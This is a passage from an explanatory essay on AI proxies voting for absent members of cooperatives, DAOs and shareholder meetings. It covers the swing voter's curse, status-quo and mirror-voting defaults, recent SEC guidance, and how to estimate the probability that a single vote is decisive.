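The formula *πs*(2*m* − 1) would have given that vote a positive value. It fails here because the vote matters only when it disagrees with the informed member, and then it is always wrong. The proxy should use the probability that its guess is right in the cases where its vote changes the result. That probability is zero here, but in the earlier calculations it equaled the proxy's overall confidence because nothing connected the proxy's mistakes to how other people voted. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. The company that wins an oil lease tends to have overestimated the oil, so a sensible bidder considers what winning would imply about its estimate.

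In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, the uninformed voters are 90% sure that the status quo is better, and they know that at least one other voter knows the truth. If they all vote for the status quo, any one of them can be decisive only when somebody has voted for change. Only informed voters would do that, and only if change is better, so each uninformed voter should switch to change. But if they all switch, each would rather switch back to the status quo. They can avoid this problem by abstaining, which leaves the decision to the informed voters.

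The model also has partisans, who want the same side whatever the facts are. Some uninformed voters should then vote, to cancel out the larger partisan group's lead. One of the paper's illustrations, scaled to an electorate of 1,000, has 360 partisans of one side, 280 of the other and 360 independents, of whom 36 are informed. Of the 324 uninformed independents, 80 vote with the smaller partisan group and 244 abstain. This ties the two sides at 360 votes each, so the 36 informed voters decide the result. In large electorates, this behaviour almost always elects the side that would have won if everybody had been informed. If all 324 uninformed independents followed the same hunch instead, they would always outvote the 36 informed ones.

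An operator with 324 uninformed proxies could carry out this plan more exactly than any crowd of people. But it would have to cast 80 votes unrelated to the views of the people they are cast for, and it would need to know how many partisans are on each side.

Real voters are seldom fully informed or completely ignorant. *Aggregating Information by Voting* models an electorate in which expertise varies by degrees. The least informed still abstain, but moderately informed voters go on voting even when there are many experts, because their votes can still improve the result. Suppose three committee members are each right about the roof 80% of the time, independently. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If two more members who are right 60% of the time join in, the figure falls to 86.9%. If the two are right 70% of the time, it rises to 90.8%. Adding them improves the result only if each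 is right more than two thirds of the time.

The 62% accuracy of the Stanford agents can't be compared with that break-even point, because it measures how often an agent predicts its principal's vote, while the committee's figures measure how often a member is right about the roof. A proxy that predicts Maria's opinion perfectly still casts an uninformed vote if Maria knows nothing about roofs. Her proxy could read the engineer's report in a few seconds, though, so it need not be as uninformed as a busy member. But if 250 proxies running on the same model all read the report, they are closer to one informed voter with 250 votes, and a single misreading could outweigh every member who understood it.

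Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested the theory with paid participants in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2010). They controlled how much each voter knew and the number of voters, and varied the share of partisans and the starting probability of each answer. Uninformed participants adjusted their behaviour to offset the partisans, as the theory predicts, though not by the full amount, and some did so more than others. Turnout, the margin of victory and how often the group reached the efficient result were all close to the predictions.

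This is good evidence that people can follow the logic without having studied it. It doesn't show that members of a real cooperative agree about what they want, because the experimenters assigned the participants' preferences.

### When the informed want something else

Leaving the decision to better-informed voters helps Maria only if they would use their knowledge as she would. If she simply hates the look of masts, no engineer's report would change her mind. She is then a partisan in the model, and partisans always do better by voting. A well-informed neighbour who likes masts would vote against what she wants.

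Kim and Fey (2005) study electorates in which the same fact makes one group want a candidate and the other group oppose him. Suppose some members care only about rents and others only about the state of the building. If the lease money will go towards rents, the first group wants the mast and the second doesn't. If it will go towards repairs, the second group wants the mast and the first doesn't. One group can still suffer from the swing voter's curse in this model, but the election may no longer produce the result a fully informed electorate would choose. In some equilibria, the candidate preferred by a minority almost certainly wins in one of the two situations, and up to two thirds of the electorate can be unhappy with the result.

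Before abstaining on these grounds, Maria's proxy would need some reason to think that the members who know about the lease want what she wants. That is plausible for a technical parameter in a DAO, where most token holders want the system to work, but less so for the mast, where the members who have studied the plans most closely may be those who would live under it. By this standard, Event Horizon's plan to have its whole pool abstain on contentious votes looks weak. People can disagree over facts, but contentious votes are also where the remaining voters are most likely to have different aims.

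### Simulations with stand-ins for absent voters

Two groups of researchers have simulated what happens when AI systems vote in place of people who are absent. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) emulated 363 elections using records of real voters in American presidential elections and in participatory budgeting in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend part of a public budget. Each Aarau voter divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects. Language models received a description of each voter and filled in a ballot.

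In the American elections, 84.5% of the models' votes matched those of the voters they represented. Most of these voters were easy to predict because the descriptions included their party and ideology. In a survey in Aarau with five invented projects, agreement was 28%. On the real ballot, the models reproduced only 5.7% of the preferences people expressed between pairs of projects.

The AI ballots matched the human ones much more closely in overall results than in individual votes, especially under a rule called equal shares. The usual method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget, which can go only to projects that voter supported. When AI ballots replaced all the human ones, the winners under equal shares and a similar proportional rule agreed 69.9% with the real winners, which Majumdar and colleagues report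 as 31.6% higher than under the usual method. Equal shares also funds more projects, which makes overlap more likely, and the advantage fell to 22.8% when they compared equal numbers of winners.

To study absence, they took 252 Aarau voters for whom they had full survey answers and removed those who seemed most likely to stay away, because they were less engaged in politics, less skilled with computers or less trusting of institutions. They then put AI stand-ins in the empty places and calculated

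recovery = (*A*<sub>AI</sub> − *A*<sub>absent</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>absent</sub>).

Here *A*<sub>absent</sub> is how closely the result without the missing voters agrees with the full result, and *A*<sub>AI</sub> is the same figure once the stand-ins have voted. If agreement is 80% without the missing voters and 90% with the stand-ins, recovery is 50%. Under equal shares, stand-ins for 94 of the 126 least engaged voters recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than stand-ins for voters chosen at random. Most of the improvement came from projects that lost funding when these voters were removed and regained it when the stand-ins voted.

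The stand-ins typically restored only one or two projects and removed about one that was wrongly funded. Equal shares also depends less on stand-ins than other rules do, because cheap projects can win with little support. It kept 84% of the winners when 80% of the voters were missing and nobody had replaced them. A good overall result therefore does not show that the stand-ins represented anyone well, since the rule may have tolerated many bad ballots, possibly including Maria's.

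The voters treated as absent in this test had all voted, so people who stay at home may differ from them. They had also told the researchers which kinds of project they preferred, and leaving that information out of the descriptions reduced agreement by 18.1%, more than leaving out anything else. A proxy lacks that information when its principal has not addressed an issue. Majumdar and colleagues say that stand-ins are meant for people who would like to take part but face obstacles, and that people who abstain on purpose may not want them.

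*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulates groups that vote together repeatedly. Perpetual voting rules keep track of past results and give more weight to members who have been losing, so that a minority sometimes gets its way. Absence distorts these weights. Under one such rule, Perpetual Consensus, everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each vote, and those who approved the winning option then lose enough weight to bring the average back to 1. An absent member appears to have approved nothing and so loses no weight, which means that someone who misses five votes returns with a weight of 6.

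In a typical run, 20 simulated voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Each delegate was a simple statistical model, not a language model, that learned a voter's priorities from the options they had approved and filled in their approvals when they were away. Under two of the three perpetual rules, absence made influence more unequal and lengthened the periods in which a voter got nothing they wanted. With delegates, both measures stayed close to their full-turnout values until voters were missing more than half of the rounds. After that, the delegates had too few past votes to learn from.

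These delegates had an easier job than Maria's proxy. The same five features described every option, and the simulated voters' priorities never changed, so a voter's past approvals were always relevant to the next choice.

Shah and colleagues also simulated ordinary approval voting, in which the option with the most approvals wins and earlier results don't count. Absences could make these results fairer. The majority group normally won every round, but the minority won rounds when enough majority members were away. If accurate delegates voted for those absent members, the majority would win those rounds too.

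## Voting for the status quo by default

An operator that doesn't trust its proxies to guess can give them a standing rule for issues on which the principal has stated no view. The proxy can vote against any change, vote with the board or whoever else proposed the motion, copy the other voters, or cast no vote. These rules don't require AI, and companies used versions of them long before language models existed.

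### What each default does to the result

Suppose a quarter of the votes in Maria's cooperative belong to members whose proxies have no instructions, and every other member votes. The table gives the support a motion needs among those other members.

| Default for the silent quarter | Majority of votes cast | Two thirds of votes cast | Majority of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote against | 66.7% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
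| Vote with the proposer | 33.3% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Copy the others' proportions | 50% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Cast no vote | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

A motion needs more than half of all votes to win a simple majority. If a quarter of the votes are an automatic no, it needs more than two thirds of the rest. With 1,000 votes, a motion that 450 of the other 750 members support loses by 550 to 450, although 60% of the members who made a decision wanted it. If a share *d* of the votes is an automatic no and the motion needs a share *t* of all votes, it needs *t*/(1 − *d*) of the rest. When a third of the votes are an automatic no, a simple majority requires more than 75% of the rest, and when half are, no motion can pass.

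If proxies instead vote with the proposer by default, the support needed falls to (*t* − *d*)/(1 − *d*). A motion that 300 of the other 750 members support then wins by 550 to 450. Voting with the board lowers the support needed for the board's own motions but raises it for motions the board opposes. It therefore protects whatever the board prefers, whether or not that is the status quo.

Copying the other members usually means splitting the silent votes in the same proportions as theirs. If 60% of the other members vote yes, the 250 silent votes divide into 150 yes and 100 no. An operator could also put all 250 votes on the leading side. This doesn't change the result under a simple majority, but it lowers the support needed among the other members for a two-thirds majority from 66.7% to 55.6%. Both methods require knowing how the others voted, so in a secret ballot only the person counting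 the votes can apply them.

Not voting is neutral only when the rule counts just the votes cast. Under a simple majority of votes cast, copying is worth no more to Maria than not voting, because neither gives her any influence over the result. Under the first two defaults, her vote does count towards the result, possibly against her interests.

The operator also has to define the status quo, because voting no doesn't always preserve it. A vote against re-election is a vote to remove a sitting director, and rejecting the annual budget may leave the cooperative unable to pay its caretaker.

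### Reasons to vote no when in doubt

If the members reject the mast, they can vote on it again next year, but if they accept it, the lease may run for twenty years. Suppose a wrongly rejected lease would cost Maria $100 before the next vote, and a wrongly accepted one would cost her $500. Her proxy thinks there is a 60% chance that the lease would suit her. With the pivot probability of 0.01 used earlier, a vote against gains her an average of $5 if the lease doesn't suit her and loses her an average of $1 if it does, so its expected value is $1.40. A vote in favour has an expected loss of $1.40. The proxy should support the lease only if the chance that it suits her is at least five in six.

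This is a good reason to vote no on the mast, but the same calculation can favour change. If the roof leaks and rain will rot the beams by spring, wrongly rejecting the repair causes the larger loss. With the two amounts reversed, the proxy should vote for the repair even if it estimates only a one in five chance that Maria would want it. Rejecting the mast might also be irreversible, since the telephone company could sign with the building across the street.

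Another argument for defaulting to no is that people themselves vote no when they are unsure. Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan made this case about American ballot measures in *Demanding Choices* (1998). If Maria votes that way, a no is the proxy's best prediction of how she would vote today. But she might vote differently after reading the lease, because it could resolve her doubts.

Always voting no is also a guess, made without considering the motion, and it is right as often as silent principals would have voted no. If they would have opposed 70% of the motions, this default is more accurate than the Stanford students' agents, which matched 62% of the students' votes. If they would have opposed 40%, it is less accurate than a coin flip. An operator can estimate the rate by asking a random sample of principals how they would have voted on past motions.

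### Status quo bias and the reversal test

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named the preference for existing arrangements in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In one experiment, participants imagined inheriting money and chose among four investments. Some read that most of the money was already in one of the four, while others were given no existing investment. More people chose an investment when it was the existing one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that a bias of this size would give an incumbent a 59% to 41% win in an election that would otherwise be tied. They also found the bias in Harvard employees' choice of health plans. New employees chose newer plans much more often than colleagues who had joined earlier, although everyone could switch each year.

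Samuelson and Zeckhauser recognised that some of this behaviour is sensible, because switching takes effort and the new option may turn out badly. But if the members who vote for themselves lean towards the status quo, their votes already reflect that caution, and an automatic no from a quarter of the cooperative adds to it.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to tell good reasons for keeping the status quo from bias toward it. Under their test, people who think that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad should also consider changing it in the other direction. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is about the best one. If they can't, they probably have a status quo bias.

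Suppose each member pays $50 a month into the cooperative's repair fund. One motion would raise this to $60 and another would cut it to $40. A proxy that defaults to the status quo votes against both, which serves Maria only if $50 suits her better than either. There may be reason to think it does, for example if an engineer worked out the figure last year or members have planned their budgets around it. But if the figure was set in 1994 and nobody remembers why, its age is no evidence that Maria would choose it.

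The mast has no level to raise or lower, but a similar check is possible. If the mast had stood on the roof for ten years and the motion were to take it down, the default would be to keep it, although nothing about Maria would have changed. If a quarter of all votes go to the default, the roof will stay as it is unless two thirds of the other members want to change it. Two cooperatives with identical members could differ for decades because one started with a mast and the other didn't.

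Members' consent might justify defaulting to the status quo in some cases, for instance when a large majority voted for the existing rule last year. But nobody may ever have voted to keep the roof bare. Maria also joined the cooperative after it had made most of its rules, and her moving into the building is weak evidence that she agrees with everything about it.

The effect also adds up across motions. Suppose the cooperative votes on 40 motions over several years, and support among the members who decide for themselves is spread evenly between 40% and 80%. Without the default, about 30 of the motions pass. If proxies cast a quarter of the votes against every motion by default, about 13 pass. A member who likes caution on any single motion may not want the cooperative to reject about two-thirds of all proposed changes.

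A status-quo default is therefore easiest to defend on motions where a wrong yes is much harder to undo than a wrong no, or where the operator has evidence that silent principals mostly oppose the kind of change proposed. It is also defensible when the principal has chosen it, knowing what it does. An operator that imposes it on all principals, for every issue they haven't addressed, has in effect changed the cooperative's majority rule.

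### Brokers and uninstructed shares

American companies have long dealt with principals who give no instructions. Most individual shareholders hold their shares through a broker, who sends them the voting papers. If a shareholder hasn't replied by the tenth day before the meeting, Rule 452 of the New York Stock Exchange lets the broker vote the shares on "routine" matters. Brokers usually voted with management, and until 2010 the exchange classed uncontested director elections as routine, so shareholders who didn't reply were helping to re-elect the board. The exchange then reclassified those elections, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred brokers from voting uninstructed shares on directors or executive pay. Approving the auditor is the main routine matter left, and the broker's vote on it still matters because it counts those shares toward the quorum.

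Silent shareholders get a different default on mergers. Brokers can't vote on a merger without instructions, and the law usually requires a majority of all outstanding shares, so silence has the same effect as a vote against. This works as a status-quo default, though nobody designed it as one. If 30% of the shares are silent, a merger needs about 71% of the rest to pass.

The Texas Stock Exchange has proposed replacing both treatments with mirror voting. *Texas Stock Exchange Proposes Mandatory “Mirror Voting” for Uninstructed Shares* (2026) reports that the proposal would end the broker's discretion and require uninstructed shares to be voted in the same proportions as the votes cast on other shares. In *So the new Texas Stock Exchange*, the law professor Lipton (2026) tentatively reads the proposal as also applying to mergers and charter amendments. If that reading is right, the merger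 in the example would need support from 50% of the shares that were voted, instead of 71%.

### Standing instructions to vote with the board

In September 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told ExxonMobil that they would not object to a new voting programme for its individual shareholders. Those who enrol give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. They can exclude mergers and contested board elections, override the instruction for a particular vote, or cancel it. The programme uses no AI, and the only standing instruction it offers is to vote with the board.

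Hunter (2026) reports in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* that Goldman Sachs received a similar letter on 28 September 2026 and Tesla received one the next day. Tesla's letter also covers any company that runs its programme the same way. Goldman's shareholders can change their vote on a single proposal or leave the programme. Tesla's can enrol at any time of year, and the company envisages websites where investors could sign up for several companies' programmes at once.

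Goldman would clearly benefit from the missing votes. In 2025 about a third of the votes cast went against $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, and the holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. For every 100 shares, roughly 50 were voted in favour, 25 were voted against and 25 were not voted. If all the silent holders had enrolled, the opposition would have shrunk from a third to a quarter without anybody changing their mind. A shareholder proposal that the board opposed would have faced automatic no votes from a quarter of the shares, as in the table, so it would have needed two thirds of the remaining votes to pass.

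Enrolment on that scale is unlikely. Hunter writes that companies made little use of these programmes in the 2026 season, when Exxon's letter was the only model. But individual investors hold roughly 30% of Goldman's shares, and the bank also plans to approach current employees and former partners, who together hold more than 7.6%.

The companies can argue that the default suits the shareholders it covers. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) cites earlier research in which 76% of retail shares were voted entirely with management. That figure can only cover shares whose owners voted, and turnout among retail shares was 32%. Owners who don't vote may have different views, although anyone who reads the terms and enrols has at least made a choice.

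Critics mainly object to the lack of alternatives. The shareholder activist James McRitchie called the programmes "blatantly one-sided", according to Hunter, and wants investors to be able to base standing instructions on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. The shareholder groups As You Sow and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, along with a Florida police pension fund, said that Exxon was conscripting individual investors' votes to dilute opposition from institutions. In October 2026 the SEC staff answered that companies need not offer an instruction to vote against the board, but that a programme may, with certain caveats, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations.

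The right to opt out protects only those who use it. Daly (2026), the SEC official who said that AI should not replace human judgment in voting, remarked in the same speech that everyone knows how much effort it takes to override a default. Under a standing instruction, nobody needs to judge the motion itself. The SEC staff can accept this without inconsistency because the shareholder has chosen the rule, whereas an adviser's AI system would be making the adviser's decision. But Maria might prefer a proxy that reads the motion and sometimes makes mistakes to a reliable rule that applies whatever the motion says.

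### Copying the other voters

The main candidates for mirror voting are index funds, which hold every company in a market index. Their very low fees leave little money to study thousands of ballots, yet they cast about a quarter of the votes at America's largest companies. The INDEX Act, a bill before Congress, would make the largest fund managers vote as their investors instruct. For investors who give no instructions, the managers would mirror the rest of the market, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mirror Voting*, a summary by Hu and colleagues. This default also requires no AI.

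To see what such rules would have done, Hu and colleagues recounted more than 600,000 votes at American companies from 2005 to 2025. In their June 2026 version, mirror voting by index funds changed 12 results, having the funds abstain changed 1,996, and applying a rule like Exxon's to all retail shares changed 1,439. They have since revised the method, and in their newer abstract they say only that mirroring would have changed fewer than half a percent of results and "potentially much less". Half a percent of the June sample is about 3,200 votes, so the figure of 12 is no longer safe to quote. They still find mirroring less disruptive than copying management or the firms that sell voting advice.

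Even a firm figure would not show that mirroring is the best rule. Judging a rule by how few past results it would have changed makes those results the standard, and they already include the index funds' votes, which the reformers object to. This is another form of the status quo bias discussed earlier. Hu and colleagues avoid it by not endorsing any reform. They also caution that they recounted old votes without modelling how investors would respond to a new rule. Lund and Talley (2026) study that response in *House of Mirrors*.

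A response seems likely because copying gives everyone else's vote more weight. If a quarter of the cooperative's 1,000 votes copy the rest, each of the other members in effect casts one and a third votes. If nine tenths copy, 100 members in effect cast all 1,000. This default is harmless when an operator runs only a few proxies, but an operator that runs most of the proxies in a small electorate would let the members who still vote independently decide the outcome.

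*Mirroring the Market* (Atkinson and Macey, 2026) shows that low turnout makes this worse. In its example, an index fund holds 50 of a company's 100 shares, and the holders of 49 of the others don't vote. The holder of the last share votes yes, the fund copies that vote, and the motion passes with 51 votes, which is both a quorum and a majority of all shares.

A less extreme version could happen in Maria's cooperative. Suppose a change to its constitution needs a majority of all 1,001 members. Of the 751 members without silent proxies, 340 vote for it, 110 vote against it and 301 don't vote. The 250 silent proxies split in the same proportions as the votes cast, which adds 189 votes for the change, so it passes with 529 votes even though only 45% of the 751 voted for it.

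Atkinson and Macey propose copying the absences too. The 250 votes would then become 113 yes, 37 no and 100 ballots never submitted, and the change would fail with 453 yes votes. They want the copied votes to leave the result as it would have been if the other voters were the whole electorate. For this, the proxy needs the voting rule for each motion and must sometimes withhold part of its votes. An operator running 250 proxies together can do that, but a single proxy can't split its one vote.

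Few investors pick mirror voting when they choose for themselves. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that it drew 1% of selections in Vanguard's voting programme, weighted by assets, compared with 38% for following the board and 28% for the fund's own policy. Investors may dislike giving up their influence, or they may never have heard of mirror voting. Either way, an operator shouldn't assume that silent principals would choose it because it looks neutral.

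### The SEC's guidance of December 2026

The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, of 2 December 2026, addresses clients with passive strategies, which include index funds and funds that choose shares by formula. An adviser and such a client can agree that the adviser will cast no votes, only record abstentions, or vote only on specified matters. The SEC notes that recorded abstentions can help a company reach its quorum. A footnote cites the September version of *Mirror Voting* for an estimate that about 3% of meetings would miss their quorum if index funds took no part. The June version estimated one in ten.

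The guidance also accepts mirror voting and pass-through voting, in which the fund asks its own investors how to vote. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that voting every share every time had become "almost an unwritten rule", according to Newsfile's *SEC Publishes Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities for Investment Advisers* (2026). The next day he said the aim was neither more votes nor fewer, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026) describes the guidance as part of the Trump administration's efforts to restrain investors who press companies on environmental and social questions. Atkins's and Bloomberg's accounts can both be true, because a default that suits a low-cost fund may also remove votes that management would rather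 not face.

The law firm K&L Gates' *Proxy Voting Gets An Opt-Out Button* (2026) notes that SEC staff had allowed such agreements since 2014, so the main change is that the commission itself now says they are allowed. The guidance covers human advisers and their contracts, not AI proxies, but its main condition would suit AI proxies too. The adviser must fully disclose the arrangement and the client must give informed consent, which can be implicit in some circumstances. If a contract gives the adviser broad discretion and doesn't mention voting, the SEC treats the authority to vote as implied, so an adviser who prefers another default has to put it in the contract.

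Maria's proxy could get the same kind of agreement when she sets it up. She might tell it to vote against anything that commits the building for more than ten years, to vote for urgent repairs, and not to vote on the colour of the stairwell. The first rule would cover the mast even though she has never mentioned it.

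## The chance that one vote decides, and what it makes asking worth

When no standing rule covers a motion, Maria's proxy has to decide whether a question is worth her time. That depends heavily on the pivot probability, *π*, which the examples so far assumed to be 0.01 but a real proxy would have to estimate.

### Treating the members as coin tosses

Suppose the other 1,000 members of the cooperative all vote, and each independently votes yes on the mast with probability 0.5. Maria's vote matters only if they split 500 to 500. The probability of that is the number of ways to pick 500 yes voters out of 1,000, divided by the 2<sup>1000</sup> ways the members could vote, which comes to 0.025. When they tie, her side wins half the time if she abstains, because a coin toss settles it, and always wins if she votes. So *π* is half the tie probability, or 0.0126. If $500 is at stake, a guess is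 60% likely to be right and an answer is 95% likely to be right, then asking is worth 2*πs*(*q* − *m*), or $4.41.

Now suppose each member votes yes with probability 0.55. The expected number of yes votes rises only from 500 to 550, but the tie probability falls to 0.00017 and *π* to about 0.00008, so the same question is worth 3 cents.

*Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2024) traces this binomial model to the original jury theorem and to early work on why people vote. It also gives a version in which the number of voters varies at random, which behaves almost identically. Both versions make the result far too predictable for a proxy to use. With 1,000 independent voters, the yes share has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. If a proxy enters 0.5, the model gives a 95% chance that the yes share will be between 47% and 53%. If it enters 0.55, the range is 52% to 58%.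 Nobody can predict a vote on a telephone mast that precisely. Members also influence one another, and a rumour about radio waves could move a hundred of them at once.

The error grows with the electorate. Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* describes two writers who got very different answers from this model. John Banzhaf assumed a probability of exactly 50% and found that one vote decides about 1 election in √*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. Jason Brennan's estimate for an American presidential election was around 1 in 10<sup>2,659</sup>, which is what the model gives for a probability such as 50.5%. The model predicts results within such a narrow range that a tie is either near the middle of it or far outside it. Ord points out that events Brennan's figure rules out for the lifetime of the universe have already happened. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state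 of Victoria, which had nearly 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote.

### Starting from a forecast

A better method begins with how uncertain the result is. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, approximate the probability of a tie by

*f*(0.5) / *n*,

where *f*(0.5) is the density of the forecast vote share at one half, meaning how much probability the forecast puts on results around 50%, per unit of vote share. If Maria's proxy thinks that any yes share between 40% and 60% is equally likely, the probability is spread over a width of 0.2 and the density is 1/0.2, or 5. The tie probability is then 5/1,000, *π* is 0.0025, and a question is worth 88 cents.

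The table compares the coin-toss model with a bell-shaped forecast that has a standard deviation of five percentage points.

| Expected yes share | *π*, coin-toss model | Value of asking | *π*, uncertain forecast | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0126 | $4.41 | 0.0040 | $1.40 |
| 52% | 0.0057 | $1.98 | 0.0037 | $1.29 |
| 55% | 0.00008 | $0.03 | 0.0024 | $0.85 |
| 60% | practically zero | $0.00 | 0.0005 | $0.19 |

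Once the proxy accounts for how little it knows, a five-point change in the expected result no longer determines whether it should ask. It would ask a question that costs 50 cents whether the expected result is 52% or 55%.

Election results favour the second method. The coin-toss model implies that the chance of deciding an election falls with the square root of the number of voters, so a hundred times as many voters make it ten times smaller. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested this on American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, as the density formula implies when forecasts are about equally uncertain. Mulligan and Hunter (2003) studied more than 56,000 American contests in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*. One in 89,000 votes for Congress and one in 15,000 for state legislatures went to a candidate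 who tied or won by a single vote. Very close results were rarer than the binomial model predicts. Still, Lucas (2026) reports Ballotpedia's count of 94 American elections decided by one vote between 2018 and 2025, almost a third of them for state legislatures.

A proxy with no proper forecast can fall back on Ord's lower bound. He assumes only that the forecast has a single peak, and shows that the probability of a decisive vote is then at least

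2*p<sub>u</sub>* / *n*,

where *p<sub>u</sub>* is the chance that the side expected to lose will win. If the mast's opponents have a 16% chance, the bound is 0.00032 and a question is worth at least 5.6 cents. The bound is low because it assumes the worst case, in which the opponents' 16% is spread evenly over every result from a bare majority to a unanimous one. Most upsets are narrow. The forecast of 55% in the table also gives the opponents a 16% chance, and it puts the value of asking at 85 cents, fifteen times the minimum. So the bound can tell a proxy that a question is worth asking, but it can't tell it that a question is not.

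Also, 1/*n* is a fair guess only for a contest that either side could win. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, welcomes Ord's proof but notes that California's presidential vote, with 15 to 20 million voters, is far less likely than 1 in 20 million to end in a tie. That doesn't contradict Ord, since the losing side there has almost no chance of winning.

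Under a two-thirds rule, *π* also depends on which way the proxy votes. A no vote lowers the yes share by twice as much as a yes vote raises it, so a no is twice as likely as a yes to change the result compared with abstaining.

### National elections

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used a forecast to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. Americans elect a president through their states, each of which has a fixed number of electoral votes, so one person's vote decides the election only if their state is tied and the national result depends on that state. Using polls available on 24 October, they ran 10,000 simulations in which the states' results could rise and fall together. For each state, they multiplied the probability that its electoral votes would be necessary to win the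 election by the probability that the state would be tied in that case.

California had an 18% chance of being necessary for an Electoral College win, but if it was, its popular vote had only a 1 in 100 million chance of being tied. New Hampshire was necessary in less than 1% of simulations, but in that case the chance of a tie there was 1 in 70,000. A vote was most likely to decide the election in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Virginia and Colorado, where the chance was about 1 in 10 million. The average American voter's chance was 1 in 60 million, and in California, New York and Texas it was closer to 1 in a billion. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, by Gelman, King and Boscardin, had earlier put the chance for 1992 at about 1 in 10 million as well, varying by a factor of about ten between states.

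These figures are reliable only where the contest is close. Gelman, Silver and Edlin used a bell curve with thick tails, to allow for surprises. An ordinary bell curve would have put Ohio's figure at 1 in 29 million instead of 1 in 32 million. For the District of Columbia, which votes overwhelmingly for one party, an ordinary curve gives 1 in a number with 85 digits, and the thick-tailed curve gives 1 in 500 billion. The difference matters little to a proxy, because a question about the District's vote is worthless on either figure. If only Maria's own interests count, a question that costs her $1 is worth asking in New Mexico only if having the right president is worth more than $14 million to her.

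They also describe a method that needs no forecast, which counts the past elections decided by fewer than 1,000 votes and divides that count by 2,000 times the total number of elections. A smaller body can use a smaller margin. If 40 of the cooperative's last 160 motions had margins under 50 votes, *π* is about 40/(100 × 160), or 0.0025. This assumes that the motion on the mast is typical, and most cooperatives will not have 160 comparable motions to count.

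### Votes that a few large holders decide

When votes have different weights, the number of voters is a poor guide to *π*. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi give the example of a body whose four members have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. A majority is 15, and any two of the three largest members have at least that many between them. The member with 2 votes can never change a result, while the other three have equal power even though one has twice as many votes as another.

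DAOs resemble this example. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) found that one to eight addresses could control between a third and a half of the tokens in ENS and Uniswap, and that 19 addresses held more than half of Compound's. Token ownership can overstate the concentration of voting power, because some of the largest holders are trading platforms, which had never used their votes when *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) examined them. But the votes people cast are concentrated too. The same paper reports that voters with more than 5% of a proposal's total vote hold 76.2% of the voting power in decisions. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) cites a study in which fewer than ten participants controlled 17 of 21 governance systems. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026),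 which examines 48 DAOs, attributes part of the concentration to the DAOs' own rules for registering, staking and delegating tokens.

Low turnout gives a small holder's vote more weight. According to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), typically only about 5% of a DAO's circulating tokens are used in a vote, so each of those tokens has twenty times the weight it would have at full turnout. (*A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*, by Droll, Kaushik and Messias, cites 15% of voting power, which would make it about seven times.) The extra weight helps only if the result is in doubt. Suppose one holder casts 30% of the votes and the rest usually divide about evenly. The side the large holder takes will then get about 65%, and a small holder's tokens can decide the result only if the other voters oppose the large holder by about five to two. A forecast made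 before it is known how the large holder will vote therefore has a peak on each side of 50%, a shape Ord considers implausible for ordinary elections. Where a DAO shows votes as they come in, a proxy can wait for the largest holders to vote and then work out whether a question is still worth asking.

In a company vote, a larger holding raises both *π* and the stakes. Suppose shareholders vote 100 million shares on a proposal, any result between 40% and 60% is equally likely, and the right outcome would add $1 to the share price. For an owner of 100 shares, *π* is 0.0000025 and the stakes are $100, so a question is worth less than a fiftieth of a cent. For a fund with a million shares, *π* is 0.025 and the stakes are $1 million, so the question is worth $17,500. The fund has 10,000 times as many shares, but the question is worth 100 million times as much to it. An institution's proxy can therefore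 justify taking up hours of a specialist's time on a vote that a small investor's proxy should never send a message about. If a founder controls 51% of the votes, neither proxy can change the result, so neither has a reason to ask on that account.

### If Maria also cares about her neighbours

The $500 stakes cover only the mast's effect on Maria. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued in 2007 that many people also vote for the good of others, and that this can make voting rational even when one vote almost never decides the outcome. Gelman, Silver and Edlin compare such a vote to a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 million chance of winning a better policy for hundreds of millions of people. The chance shrinks as the electorate grows, but the prize grows with the number of people affected, so the two effects roughly cancel.

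Suppose the better outcome is worth an average of $100 to each of the other 1,000 members, and Maria values a dollar of theirs as much as ten cents of her own. That adds $10,000 to her stakes. If results between 40% and 60% are equally likely, this raises the value of a question from 88 cents to $18.38. In a city of a million people voting on a similar plan, her own $500 stake would make a question worth less than a tenth of a cent, but her concern for the others would add $17.50.

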